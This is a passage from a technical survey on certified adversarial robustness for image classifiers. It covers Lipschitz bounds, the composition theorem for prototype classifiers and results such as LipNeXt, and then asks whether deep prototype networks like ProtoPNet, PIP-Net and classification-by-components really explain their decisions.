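Large networks can behave in the same way. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) examined inputs near a CIFAR-10 image. In a standard 56-layer network, the winning class scored 10.2 higher than the runner-up, but this lead vanished within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network designed to limit stretching had a certified radius of about 0.24.

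### The composition theorem

Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, a conference paper from April 2026, proved how a guarantee for embeddings carries over to inputs. They make two assumptions about an input x:

- The classifier gives the same answer for every embedding within a distance ε of φ(x).
- The network stretches distances from x by at most a factor L, so ‖φ(x) - φ(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x - y‖ for every input y.

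The whole classifier then gives the same answer for every input within ε/L of x. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let y be any input with ‖x - y‖ ≤ ε/L.
2. By the second assumption, ‖φ(x) - φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ε/L = ε.
3. By the first assumption, the classifier gives φ(y) the same answer as φ(x).

Khalid and Paaßen call their theorem "somewhat trivial". If the network is linear, L is the largest singular value, and the theorem gives the same bound as for GMLVQ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives a similar result for networks that output class scores, where the highest score's lead over the others replaces the margin.

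The theorem doesn't depend on how ε is obtained. It can be the hypothesis margin, the distance to the midplane between two embedded prototypes, which is larger than that margin, or a radius proved for another kind of classifier, such as a radial basis function classifier.

In the example with one feature, the network's largest stretch is L = 100, so the certified radius is 3.1/100, or 0.031, while the true radius is 0.13. The certified radius is smaller because L is set by the steepest part of the network, and most of the path from 0.9 to the border is flat. The proof only requires a bound on the stretch from x to inputs within ε/L. Between 0.9 and 1.03, that stretch is at most 3.1/0.13, or about 24, and dividing the margin by this local bound gives the exact radius. But finding such a bound requires knowing how the network behaves at every nearby point, which is hard when the input has thousands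 of features.

### Why a smaller L may not help

Reducing L does not necessarily increase the certified radius ε/L, because the margin ε is a distance between embeddings and also shrinks when the network brings them closer together. As with rescaling the matrix Ω in GMLVQ, multiplying every embedding by 0.1 reduces both L and ε to a tenth, so the radius and all decisions stay the same.

If L holds for all pairs of inputs, the margin certificate also cannot exceed half the pixel distance between the two prototype images, whatever the value of L. By the triangle inequality, the margin is at most half the distance between φ(w+) and φ(w-), and that distance is at most L‖w+ - w-‖. A network can come close to this limit only if it applies the stretching that L allows mostly to differences between the classes.

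In the extreme case, a network that gives every input the same embedding has L = 0, but all its margins are zero and it can't classify anything. Brau and colleagues therefore describe building a network with a known L and training it for large margins as separate tasks. Without the second, the certificates are correct but close to zero.

### Training with random neighbours

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues extended the work with more attacks and a closer look at whether training achieves the desired L. For each training image x, they create a neighbour y by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel. They then add a penalty to the training loss if the network stretches the distance between x and y too much:

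max(0, ‖φ(x) - φ(y)‖² - L² ‖x - y‖²)

The penalty is zero if the stretch is at most L, and a weight λ sets its importance relative to the ordinary classification loss. The main experiments used L = 0.032 and λ = 10. For MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, so a typical neighbour is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 away from the image. The network should move the embedding by no more than 0.032 × 2.8 ≈ 0.09.

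Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers train the network together with an ordinary linear classification layer, using the penalty. In the second, they freeze the network and fit other classifiers to its embeddings, including a linear support vector machine, which separates classes by a flat border with a large margin, and GLVQ with one prototype per class.

Each GLVQ prototype starts as a random training image. Training adjusts its pixels, and the classifier passes the adjusted image through the frozen network to compute distances. The prototypes therefore remain images that a person can look at, unlike vectors learned directly in the embedding space.

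This method takes little compute because each training step adds only one pass of the neighbours through the network. Adversarial training must run an attack on every example, which takes several forward and backward passes.

### The November 2026 results

The researchers compared the linear layer, the support vector machine and GLVQ, each on a network trained with the penalty and on one trained without it. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 9,469 photographs from Imagenette, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows the results for GLVQ. The last two columns give the average ℓ2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to alter the decision. This attack searches for a small change that does so.

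| Data | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | ℓ2 change, no penalty | ℓ2 change, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

The penalty helped most on MNIST, where it nearly doubled the ℓ2 change that the attack needed, without reducing accuracy. The team also tested ℓ∞ changes with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. For changes of up to 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while every model without the penalty fell to almost zero. The one-step method left accuracy at 81% for changes of the same size, so it would again have overstated the robustness.

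However, comparing images to prototypes pixel by pixel gives better robustness on this data set. Voráček and Hein proved that the GLVQ classifier with ℓ∞ distance has a robust accuracy of at least 80.8% for changes of up to 0.3. With the embedding, clean accuracy is about two points higher than this classifier's, but robustness is much lower even against a smaller attack, and it is not proven.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty made no difference to the ℓ2 change needed, although GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust of the six models under projected gradient descent. The small gain on Imagenette, from 0.387 to 0.414, is well within the noise. The average change needed for the linear layer without the penalty varied more than that between two runs of the Carlini-Wagner attack, going from 0.36 to 0.46. Under projected gradient descent on Imagenette, the support vector machine with the penalty did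 best, followed by GLVQ with the penalty.

The choice of classifier often mattered more than the penalty. Among the models trained without the penalty, GLVQ was the most robust against the one-step attack on all three data sets. Khan and colleagues cannot fully explain this, because the composition theorem applies in the same way to GLVQ and the support vector machine.

Part of the difference may come from the attacks. They used the GLVQ loss against GLVQ and cross-entropy against the other two classifiers, so they may not have been equally effective. Projected gradient descent also started from only one random point per image. The team recommends repeating the tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Voráček and Hein had already adapted it to prototypes by scoring each class by the negative distance to its closest prototype.

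### Why these results are not certificates

The composition theorem requires the bound L to hold for every input near the test image. The penalty only encourages this for random neighbours of training images, and even there the network often exceeds L. The table shows the effect of increasing the weight λ with L fixed at 0.032. The average stretch is the mean ratio of embedding distance to pixel distance over the sampled pairs.

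| Data | λ | Pairs that exceed L | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
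| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

At the setting used for the attacks, λ = 10, a quarter of the MNIST pairs and almost all of the CIFAR-10 pairs exceed the limit. Stricter enforcement barely reduces accuracy on MNIST but reduces it severely on Imagenette. Some of that loss may be due to slow training, since every model was trained for 50 passes through the data and the networks with the penalty were still behind at that point.

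Even if no sampled pair exceeded L, there would still be no certificate, because sampling can miss the steep part of the network. In the one-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 around the input 0.9 would reach that part only about once in 2,300 samples. All the other samples would have a stretch of exactly 1.

With many features, random noise is even less informative because it is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. For example, a linear network for MNIST could stretch one direction by a factor of 1 and ignore all others. Only about one thirty-fifth of the length of a random change lies along that direction, so the average stretch over random pairs is about 0.028, the value Khan and colleagues measured on MNIST. An attacker who moves along that direction gets the full factor of 1, about 30 times the intended L. If a linear network instead spread the same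 average stretch evenly over 16 directions, one for each feature of the MNIST embedding, its largest stretch would still be about 0.2.

These calculations are for linear networks, so they don't give the trained network's true constant, but they show how misleading it would be to divide the margin by 0.032. They also cast doubt on how Khan and colleagues interpreted the penalty, which was almost always zero when L was about 0.7 or more. The team took this as a sign that ordinary training already keeps the network from stretching distances by more than a factor of L. The measurement supports this only for random directions, which an attacker has no reason to choose.

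### An error that made the attacks too weak

Khan and colleagues also report a mistake in their preliminary experiments with L = 1. The attacks were supposed to raise only the classification loss, but the team had accidentally left the penalty in the loss that the attacks used. The penalty is used only in training and plays no part in the classifier's decisions, so its gradient steered the attacks away from the changes most likely to alter a decision. This made the classifier look much more robust than it was, and the team warns other researchers against the same error.

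The April conference paper also used L = 1, with a weight of 10, and tested only the one-step attack. It reported that GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most robust model. There are two reasons to be cautious about those results. Khan and colleagues do not say whether the error affected them, and they later found that a penalty with L = 1 is almost always zero. They would therefore not expect the penalty to change the network much, though they did not test this directly.

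The April tests on MNIST also used ℓ∞ changes of up to 6.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the later paper, a change of 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can get much more than a tenth of the digits right under the best attack, so any higher accuracy would mean that the attack had missed changes that cause errors.

An error like this can't inflate a certificate, but a wrong bound on L can.

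### Networks whose bound holds by construction

Computing the smallest valid L for a network is NP-hard, even with only two layers. But a certificate can use any valid L, such as the product of the largest stretches of the individual layers. A linear layer's largest stretch is the largest singular value of its matrix. The most common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, never stretches distances.

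The product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve all distances, as a rotation does. A network of orthogonal layers and suitable activation functions has L = 1, however many layers it has. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train one:

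- A penalty can push each layer's matrix toward an orthogonal one. In practice it gets close but doesn't guarantee the result.
- The layer can compute its matrix from freely adjustable numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For two features, one such formula turns a single number into a rotation by that angle. Training may change the angle in any way without ever stretching a distance.
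- The training algorithm can move only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The last two methods enforce the bound by construction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the third method to train much larger networks than before. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, including certified accuracy for three sizes of ℓ2 change. The second network's training data also included images from an image generator.

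| Network | Clean | Up to 0.14 | Up to 0.28 | Up to 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million parameters, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These figures imply an average certified radius of at least 0.24 for the first network, even if misclassified images count as zero. The attack on GLVQ with the sampled penalty needed an average change of only 0.194. The first network's guaranteed minimum is therefore higher, on average, than the upper limit the attack established for GLVQ. The comparison is not a fair test of the two training methods, because Khan and colleagues deliberately used very small networks. But it shows that a strict bound on L doesn't have to destroy accuracy on photographs, although the results with λ = 100 might suggest that it does.

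The method loses more accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A network with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% for changes up to 0.14. The method also restricts the design of the network, because standard attention layers, which are central to most large modern models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a network with attention layers at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

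Randomized smoothing is another way to get a bound. It averages a network's answers over all possible Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The resulting classifier's transformed scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, no matter how steep the original network is.

Even a bound that holds by construction depends on correct software. A common method for computing the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a check of a widely used program for certifying networks. In one demonstration, flaws in the program led it to certify 98.42% of MNIST test images against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

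None of the networks in the table use prototypes. In principle, GLVQ could use the embeddings of such a network. Because L would be 1, the margin between embeddings would certify robustness to pixel changes without dividing it by L.

### A certificate in a perceptual distance

In 2022, Voráček and Hein measured the size of attacks in a network's feature space instead of limiting how much the network stretches distances. They used LPIPS, a distance meant to match how different two images look to people. LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, a fixed image-recognition network, and collects the features from several layers. It then scales the features at each position in the image to a standard length and takes the Euclidean distance between the resulting embeddings.

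Since this is a Euclidean distance, the midplane formula gives a certificate in LPIPS. The researchers improved it by considering only the embeddings that are possible. AlexNet's features are never negative, and the scaling places them on spheres of known size. With just two features, for example, every embedding would lie on a quarter of a circle with radius 1. Suppose w+ and the image's embedding are both at (1, 0), and w- is at (0.8, 0). The midplane, where the first feature is 0.9, is only 0.1 away in a straight line. But embeddings must lie on the circle, which meets the midplane at (0.9, 0.44), 0.45 away from the image's embedding. The true radius is therefore at least 0.45, more than four times the simple estimate.

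The prototype w- in this example is not on the circle, so no image has that embedding. Voráček and Hein learned their prototypes as free vectors in the embedding space, without requiring them to correspond to images. This improved accuracy, but a person can no longer look at the prototypes directly.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 49.2% for the pixel-space prototypes. Its certified accuracy in LPIPS was 40.5%, and its accuracy under an attack designed for this distance was 70.3%. A neural network from an earlier study, trained on attacks in the same distance, had a clean accuracy of 71.6% but an accuracy of only 9.8% under attack.

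The results were very different under attacks limited by the size of the pixel change:

| ℓ∞ change | Accuracy | ℓ2 change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 shifts each colour value by up to about 3% of its range, which is hard to see. At an ℓ2 size of 0.25, the prototypes compared in pixel space keep 36.4% accuracy, more than the perceptual classifier, although their clean accuracy is much lower.

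No image withstood the largest ℓ∞ attack, so even the 40.5% with a certificate must have changed class. This does not contradict the certificate, because the successful changes to those images were tiny in pixels but larger in LPIPS than the certificate covers.

Voráček and Hein's classifier is much more robust in LPIPS than the defence from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), but it doesn't match that defence's robustness to pixel changes. This is a problem for the idea that LPIPS captures what people notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* argues that limits on this distance closely approximate the set of all imperceptible changes that can fool a model, and that defences based on it carry over to attacks not used in training. Voráček and Hein leave open whether robustness in LPIPS leads to robustness in other norms. The earlier network may have become robust to pixel changes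 because of how it was trained rather than because LPIPS covers them.

### From perceptual distance back to pixels

The composition theorem could turn an LPIPS certificate into one for pixels, but only with a bound on how much LPIPS stretches pixel differences. AlexNet was not built to keep this stretching small, and scaling its features to unit length adds to it. Suppose two features at some position in the image are (0.001, 0), which scale to (1, 0). Raising the second feature by 0.001 gives (0.71, 0.71) after scaling, a distance of 0.77 from (1, 0). The scaling has stretched the change more than 700 times, and this factor grows without limit as the original features approach zero.

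Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, found a similar weakness in DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance that combines several large networks. When they altered images in ways that people would not notice, the DreamSim distance between the altered images and the originals was as large as the distance between visibly different pictures.

They solved the problem by training a network with L = 1 to imitate DreamSim's embeddings. To avoid dividing by tiny lengths, their method gives no answer when an embedding is shorter than 1, which did not happen for any image in their main data set. It scales all other embeddings to length 1, which never increases the distances between them.

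The classifier decides which of two reference images is more similar to a third image, so it works as a nearest prototype classifier with two image prototypes. Its certified ℓ2 radius in pixels is the difference between the two perceptual distances, divided by the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the reference images. For embeddings of length 1, this equals the midplane formula with L = 1. The method therefore gives a guarantee in pixel space while using a distance learned from human judgements.

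That guarantee is also specific to its norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.42 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.42/√3,072, or just under 2/255. Many changes that people would ignore also fall outside the guarantee. Moving a 20-pixel-tall white stroke sideways by one pixel is an ℓ2 change of 6.3, about 15 times the largest radius in the table for LipNeXt.

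## Whether prototypes in deep networks still explain decisions

Comparing embeddings makes prototype classifiers more accurate on photographs but changes what the prototypes explain. With a shallow LVQ classifier, a reader can subtract a prototype from the input and see which features account for the distance. The reader can still look at pictures of a deep model's prototypes, but the decision depends on distances between embeddings, whose features usually have no known meaning.

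### Two designs

In the whole-example design, each prototype stands for a complete input. Li, Liu and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018 that uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns an image into an embedding and a decoder network turns an embedding back into an image. The prototypes are points in the embedding space, so the decoder can turn them into images. The model computes the distance from the input's embedding to every prototype, and a final linear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these distances, with learned weights. In Khan and colleagues' model, the prototypes are images, so it needs no decoder.

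The part-prototype design compares patches of an image. Its best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2019. It classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid, often 7 by 7, with a vector of features at each position.
2. The model compares every prototype, which is a vector of the same length, with the vectors at all 49 positions. It turns each squared distance D into a similarity, log((D + 1)/(D + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 when D is 0, 2.4 when D is 0.1 and 0.7 when D is 1.
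3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity.
4. A linear layer multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image of the same class. It can therefore show the user a real patch, such as a beak, next to the part of the new photograph that matched it. The user also sees how similar the two are and how much weight that similarity gets. But the explanation doesn't show why the network places the two patches close together, and it leaves out most of the prototypes, since a model for 200 bird species typically has 2,000. Because ProtoPNet adds up many similarities, it is not a nearest prototype classifier, and the hypothesis margin doesn't apply to it.

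ProtoPool and PIP-Net are two successors that appear in many comparisons. ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype. PIP-Net uses each feature in its grid as a prototype instead of having separate prototype vectors, and it allows no negative weights.

### Pictures that mislead

Two images can be close together in the embedding space without looking alike to a person. A prototype's picture can also mislead people about its role in the decision. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example from a model that separates the digit 0 from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. The decoder draws one of the model's four prototypes as a clear 0, but when the weights are converted into shares, 66% of this prototype's weight goes to the class "others".

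The paper overstates this prototype's effect by treating it as decisive for the wrong class. The twelve test images closest to it were all zeros, and the model classified them all correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed it. But a user who saw only the picture would still have misjudged its effect.

Another experiment in the same paper used random prototypes, kept fixed during training, in a model for all ten digits. Accuracy was about as high as before, and the decoder still turned the prototypes into sharp digits. A sharp picture therefore doesn't show that a prototype was learned from the data, because the encoder and decoder can adapt to any set of points.

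Giving each prototype a fixed class label, as LVQ does, prevents the contradictory vote but doesn't ensure that the network's measure of similarity matches people's. One way to address this is to show people many matches for each prototype and let them judge what the matches have in common. In *Tell me why* (2025), people looked at 50 images for each prototype. One prototype matched a bird's breast in every image, and another matched humans in 82% of them. A third responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures, which probably reflects a bias in the data. Prototypes can thus expose a fault even when they don't fully explain a decision. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) builds on this idea with a tool that lets lay users remove prototypes that match irrelevant patches.

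### Highlights that move

Part-prototype networks keep only the best match for each prototype, so a tiny change in similarity can move the highlighted region. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 2.41 to the bird's head and 2.40 to its wing. Lowering the first value by 0.02 moves the highlight from the head to the wing, although the prototype's score drops by only 0.01. The predicted class will almost certainly stay the same, but the user gets a different explanation.

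The highlight may also mark the wrong pixels. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, which assumes that each position depends only on the pixels beneath it. In a deep network, each position usually depends on a much larger area. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) therefore used a method that traces the similarity back through the network to the pixels.

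Training can make the matches between image patches and prototypes more stable. PIP-Net trains on two altered views of the same patch, and its loss is lower when both activate the same prototype. *PINet* (Shin, Bae and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the features of real images with those of empty inputs, and reports that accuracy and the location of the highlights hold up well under noise.

### Weights that overrule similarity

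In a nearest prototype classifier, the most similar prototype determines the class. When a linear layer weights the similarities, a less similar prototype can have more influence on the decision. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, found that PIP-Net's weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so the same similarity counts about 60% more, on average, for the blue jay. In one example, PIP-Net misclassified a fish crow as a common raven. The best match was a feather pattern that correctly indicated the crow, but a weaker match with a hooked beak had a larger weight.

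A list of the best matches can also omit what settles the decision. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with two invented penguin photographs:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photo 1 | Similarity, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
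| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal penguin's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal penguin's crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In the first photo, the royal penguin class scores 115 and the emperor 47. In the second, the emperor scores 137 and the royal penguin 115. The best match in both photos is the royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that names only the best match is the same for both.

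Soria and colleagues propose listing enough prototypes to guarantee the predicted class. Their simplest method adds prototypes one at a time, starting with the most similar. It stops when the unlisted prototypes could not change the class, whatever similarities they had between zero and the lowest one listed. ProtoPNet explanations often list ten prototypes, but this method needed an average of 25 for cars, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for birds. It needed fewer than ten only for MNIST.

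From these averages, the team concludes that nearly all the usual explanations are misleading. The method doesn't prove that much, because many of the combinations it considers may not correspond to any real image. A second method uses the triangle inequality to rule out some of them, since a patch close to one prototype can't also be close to another prototype far from the first. For correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, this cut the average list from 37 items to 7. For birds, it still needed 671 pairs of patches and prototypes, far too many to read.

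The lists of prototypes were much longer for misclassified images. For cars, the simple method needed 12 prototypes when the model was right and 141 when it was wrong. The length of the list alone may therefore be a useful warning that the model has made a mistake.

### Classification-by-components

Saralajew and colleagues address the problem of weights by restricting them. They start from classification-by-components (CBC), a 2019 method whose components resemble prototypes but have no class label. A component's presence in the input can be evidence for a class, and so can its absence. Using absence as evidence is called negative reasoning. A component can also be irrelevant to a class.

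In the original CBC, each class splits a weight of 1 between "present", "absent" and "ignore" for every component. The class's score is the weight that agrees with the input divided by all the weight not given to "ignore". Dividing in this way leads to contradictory explanations. Suppose a model has one component and detects it with certainty. A class that gives it 0.9 for "present" and 0.1 for "ignore" scores 0.9/0.9, or 1. A class that gives it 0.001 for "present" and 0.999 for "ignore" scores 0.001/0.001, also 1. The second class treats the component as almost irrelevant, yet detecting that component makes the class certain.

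Training also tends to end in poor solutions because many settings give the same score. On MNIST, the original CBC learned several identical components for the digit 0 and none for 4, 5, 8 and 9.

The new version removes "ignore" and gives each class its own component weights, which add up to 1. A class that doesn't need a component can set its weight to zero. The score of a class is

p = Σ b · [r · q + (1 - r) · (1 - q)]

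The sum runs over all components. For each one, q is the degree to which the model detects it, from 0 to 1, b is its weight for the class, and r is 1 if the component should be present and 0 if it should be absent. Values of r between 0 and 1 are also possible.

Suppose a model must decide whether a digit is a 7 or a 9 using two components, a sharp corner and a closed loop. Its detection score is 0.9 for the corner and 0.2 for the loop.

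| Component | Detected | Rule for 7 | Adds to 7 | Rule for 9 | Adds to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.9 | Present, weight 0.5 | 0.45 | Absent, weight 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Loop | 0.2 | Absent, weight 0.5 | 0.40 | Present, weight 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Score | | | 0.85 | | 0.17 |

The answer is 7, and nearly half of the evidence for it is the absence of a loop. A CBC trained on small patches of MNIST digits learned similar rules, including separate ones for sevens with and without a crossbar.

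### The link to radial basis functions

A radial basis function (RBF) classifier computes a value for each of its centres that falls as the input moves away from that centre, then adds up these values with learned weights. The new CBC has the same form. In the example, the score for 7 equals 0.5 + 0.5 × corner - 0.5 × loop, and the score for 9 equals 0.3 - 0.3 × corner + 0.7 × loop. An ordinary RBF classifier can use any weights, but the CBC allows only those that follow from shares and rules, so a reader can compare them.

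Saralajew and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet and most of its successors also place an RBF classifier on top of a network. They think this helps explain why such models are often good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Far from every centre, all the values are close to zero, so no class stands out. Negative reasoning can weaken this protection. If the model detects neither a corner nor a loop, the 7 in the example still scores 0.5, while the 9 scores only 0.3.

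### The guarantee and the loss

For a CBC without a neural network, the paper proves a lower bound on the robust radius. The detection of a component c is exp(-‖x - c‖/τ), where τ sets how quickly detection fades with distance. By the triangle inequality, a change of size s can divide or multiply each detection by at most u = exp(s/τ). The worst case for the 7 in the example is that the corner fades as much as possible while the loop grows as much as possible. Its lead over the 9 is then at least

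0.72/u + 0.2 - 0.24u

Without an attack, u is 1 and the lead is 0.68. The expression reaches zero at u = 2.20, so no change smaller than τ × ln 2.20, or about 0.79τ, can alter the decision. If τ is 2, the certified radius is about 1.58.

If each class relies on the presence of a single component and all components share the same τ, the bound equals the hypothesis margin. If τ differs between components, the bound uses the smallest value.

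The bound is positive for correctly classified inputs and negative for misclassified ones, so training can increase it directly, up to a chosen limit. Tests of this robustness loss on MNIST used 20 components, which for GLVQ means two prototypes per digit. The table shows results with squared distances for ℓ2 changes of up to 1, and the figures under attack come from AutoAttack. Tangent components are flat subspaces, like the prototypes of GTLVQ.

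| Classifier | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary RBF classifier | 92.2% | 61.9% | no bound |
| Original CBC | 81.8% | 62.0% | no bound |
| New CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| New CBC, robustness loss | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| GTLVQ | 94.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% |
| New CBC, tangent components | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

The new CBC beats GLVQ on clean images and under attack, but its certificate is almost useless here. With squared distances, the bound also depends on the distance to the farthest component, even if that component hardly affects the decision. With unsquared distances and one shared τ, certified accuracy rises to 36.0%, compared with 32.4% for GLVQ.

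In the table, the robustness loss raises certified accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by five points. With unsquared distances and one shared τ, it gives a certified accuracy of 35.1%, slightly below the ordinary loss's result. The robustness loss helps most when each component has its own τ.

The theorem unnecessarily halves the radius for tangent components, because moving the input by s changes its distance to a flat subspace by at most s, as with GTLVQ. In one version with unsquared distances and the robustness loss, the published certificate covers 61.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.3% at 1. Without the halving, every certified radius would double, and coverage at 1 would rise to 61.0%, close to GTLVQ's 63.2%.

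### The deep version

For photographs, the team replaced PIP-Net's final layer with the new CBC. They used three datasets that require fine distinctions between bird species (CUB), car models and pet breeds.

| Model | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 88.9% | 87.2% |
| ProtoViT | 85.8% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| New CBC | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
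| New CBC, positive evidence only | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

The paper credits the gain over PIP-Net to negative reasoning, because accuracy collapses without it. But PIP-Net also uses only positive evidence and still reaches 84.3% on birds. The collapse must therefore come largely from forcing each class's weights to add to 1, a restriction that negative reasoning makes workable.

A person can read a model's weights and still be unable to interpret the components they apply to. When Saralajew and colleagues examined their deep model's scores for a crow, they could not interpret the component that gave the strongest evidence for the wrong answer, raven. In another case, the absence of water in the background counted as evidence for a cardinal, which reflects where people photograph cardinals. They call their model partially interpretable at best, and they consider it misleading to call any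 deep prototype network interpretable without that qualification.

The robustness guarantee doesn't apply to the deep model either. The model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the team could not reliably train exponential detections on top of a deep network and used a different similarity measure instead. Even if the model met the conditions, the guarantee would cover only changes to the embedding.

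### What the measurements show

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures, including how well the highlights cover the relevant pixels and how much the prototypes differ from one another. They count a prototype as "active" if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the image. These are some of their results for birds.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes used | Active per image |
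|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPNet has more than 1,300 active prototypes, but only 0.7% of its final weights differ from zero, so each class uses an average of 14 prototypes. That is few enough to list, but explaining why one class beat the 199 others takes many more.

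Pruning is supposed to remove prototypes that match the background. It barely changed how much the highlights overlapped with the background, so it apparently removed the wrong ones. The reported loss of accuracy from pruning is one point, which is within the variation between runs.

The stability test slightly changed brightness, contrast and colour and added noise, blur and JPEG compression, all at once. PIP-Net's prototypes moved least, as expected from its training. More stable prototypes did not always make decisions more stable. Pruning made the ranking of ProtoPNet's prototypes slightly more stable on birds and cars, but the model's class scores changed as much as before pruning.

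You can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its explanations are stable. *OPAL* (2026) removed two mechanisms from its prototype network and found that accuracy stayed the same, but the prototypes matched the same body part much less consistently and were less stable under noise. PIP-Net was again the most stable model. All these tests used random or fixed changes, so an attacker who targets the explanation could probably change it much more.

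### Studies with people

Most studies with participants test whether people understand a prototype, which is easier than understanding a decision. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 people judged whether the patches of a prototype belonged together, and could split the prototype into two concepts if the patches did not. *DisParQ* (2026) used a harder task, in which 120 participants saw a prototype and had to pick which of four regions in a new image the model had matched to it, or "none of the above". Someone who always answers correctly knows what the prototype matches, but still doesn't know which class the match supports or how much it affects the decision.

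*ProDG* (2026) comes closer to testing whether explanations reflect a model's decisions. Participants saw an image with two explanations, one based on the classes the model had activated most strongly and the other on random classes. On ImageNet, they picked the right one significantly more often than chance. The test is modest because random classes are often easy to rule out.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether prototypes help people foresee mistakes. Two groups of 25 people watched a program drive a simulated racing car, and only one group saw prototypes of its decisions. That group anticipated the program's failures better but did not report more confidence. This is the most useful of these results because foreseeing failures is a main reason to want an explanation, although the groups were small and the task was a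 game.

### Are robustness and interpretability one property?

Khan and colleagues argue that robustness and interpretability are closely connected, because no recognizable feature can explain a decision that an invisible change reverses. On this view, a good model changes its answer only when a person would change theirs.

Some evidence links robustness to interpretability. Tsipras and colleagues found that the features of robust networks match human perception more closely. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) found that training networks to be less sensitive to small changes in their input also made their mistakes look more plausible to people.

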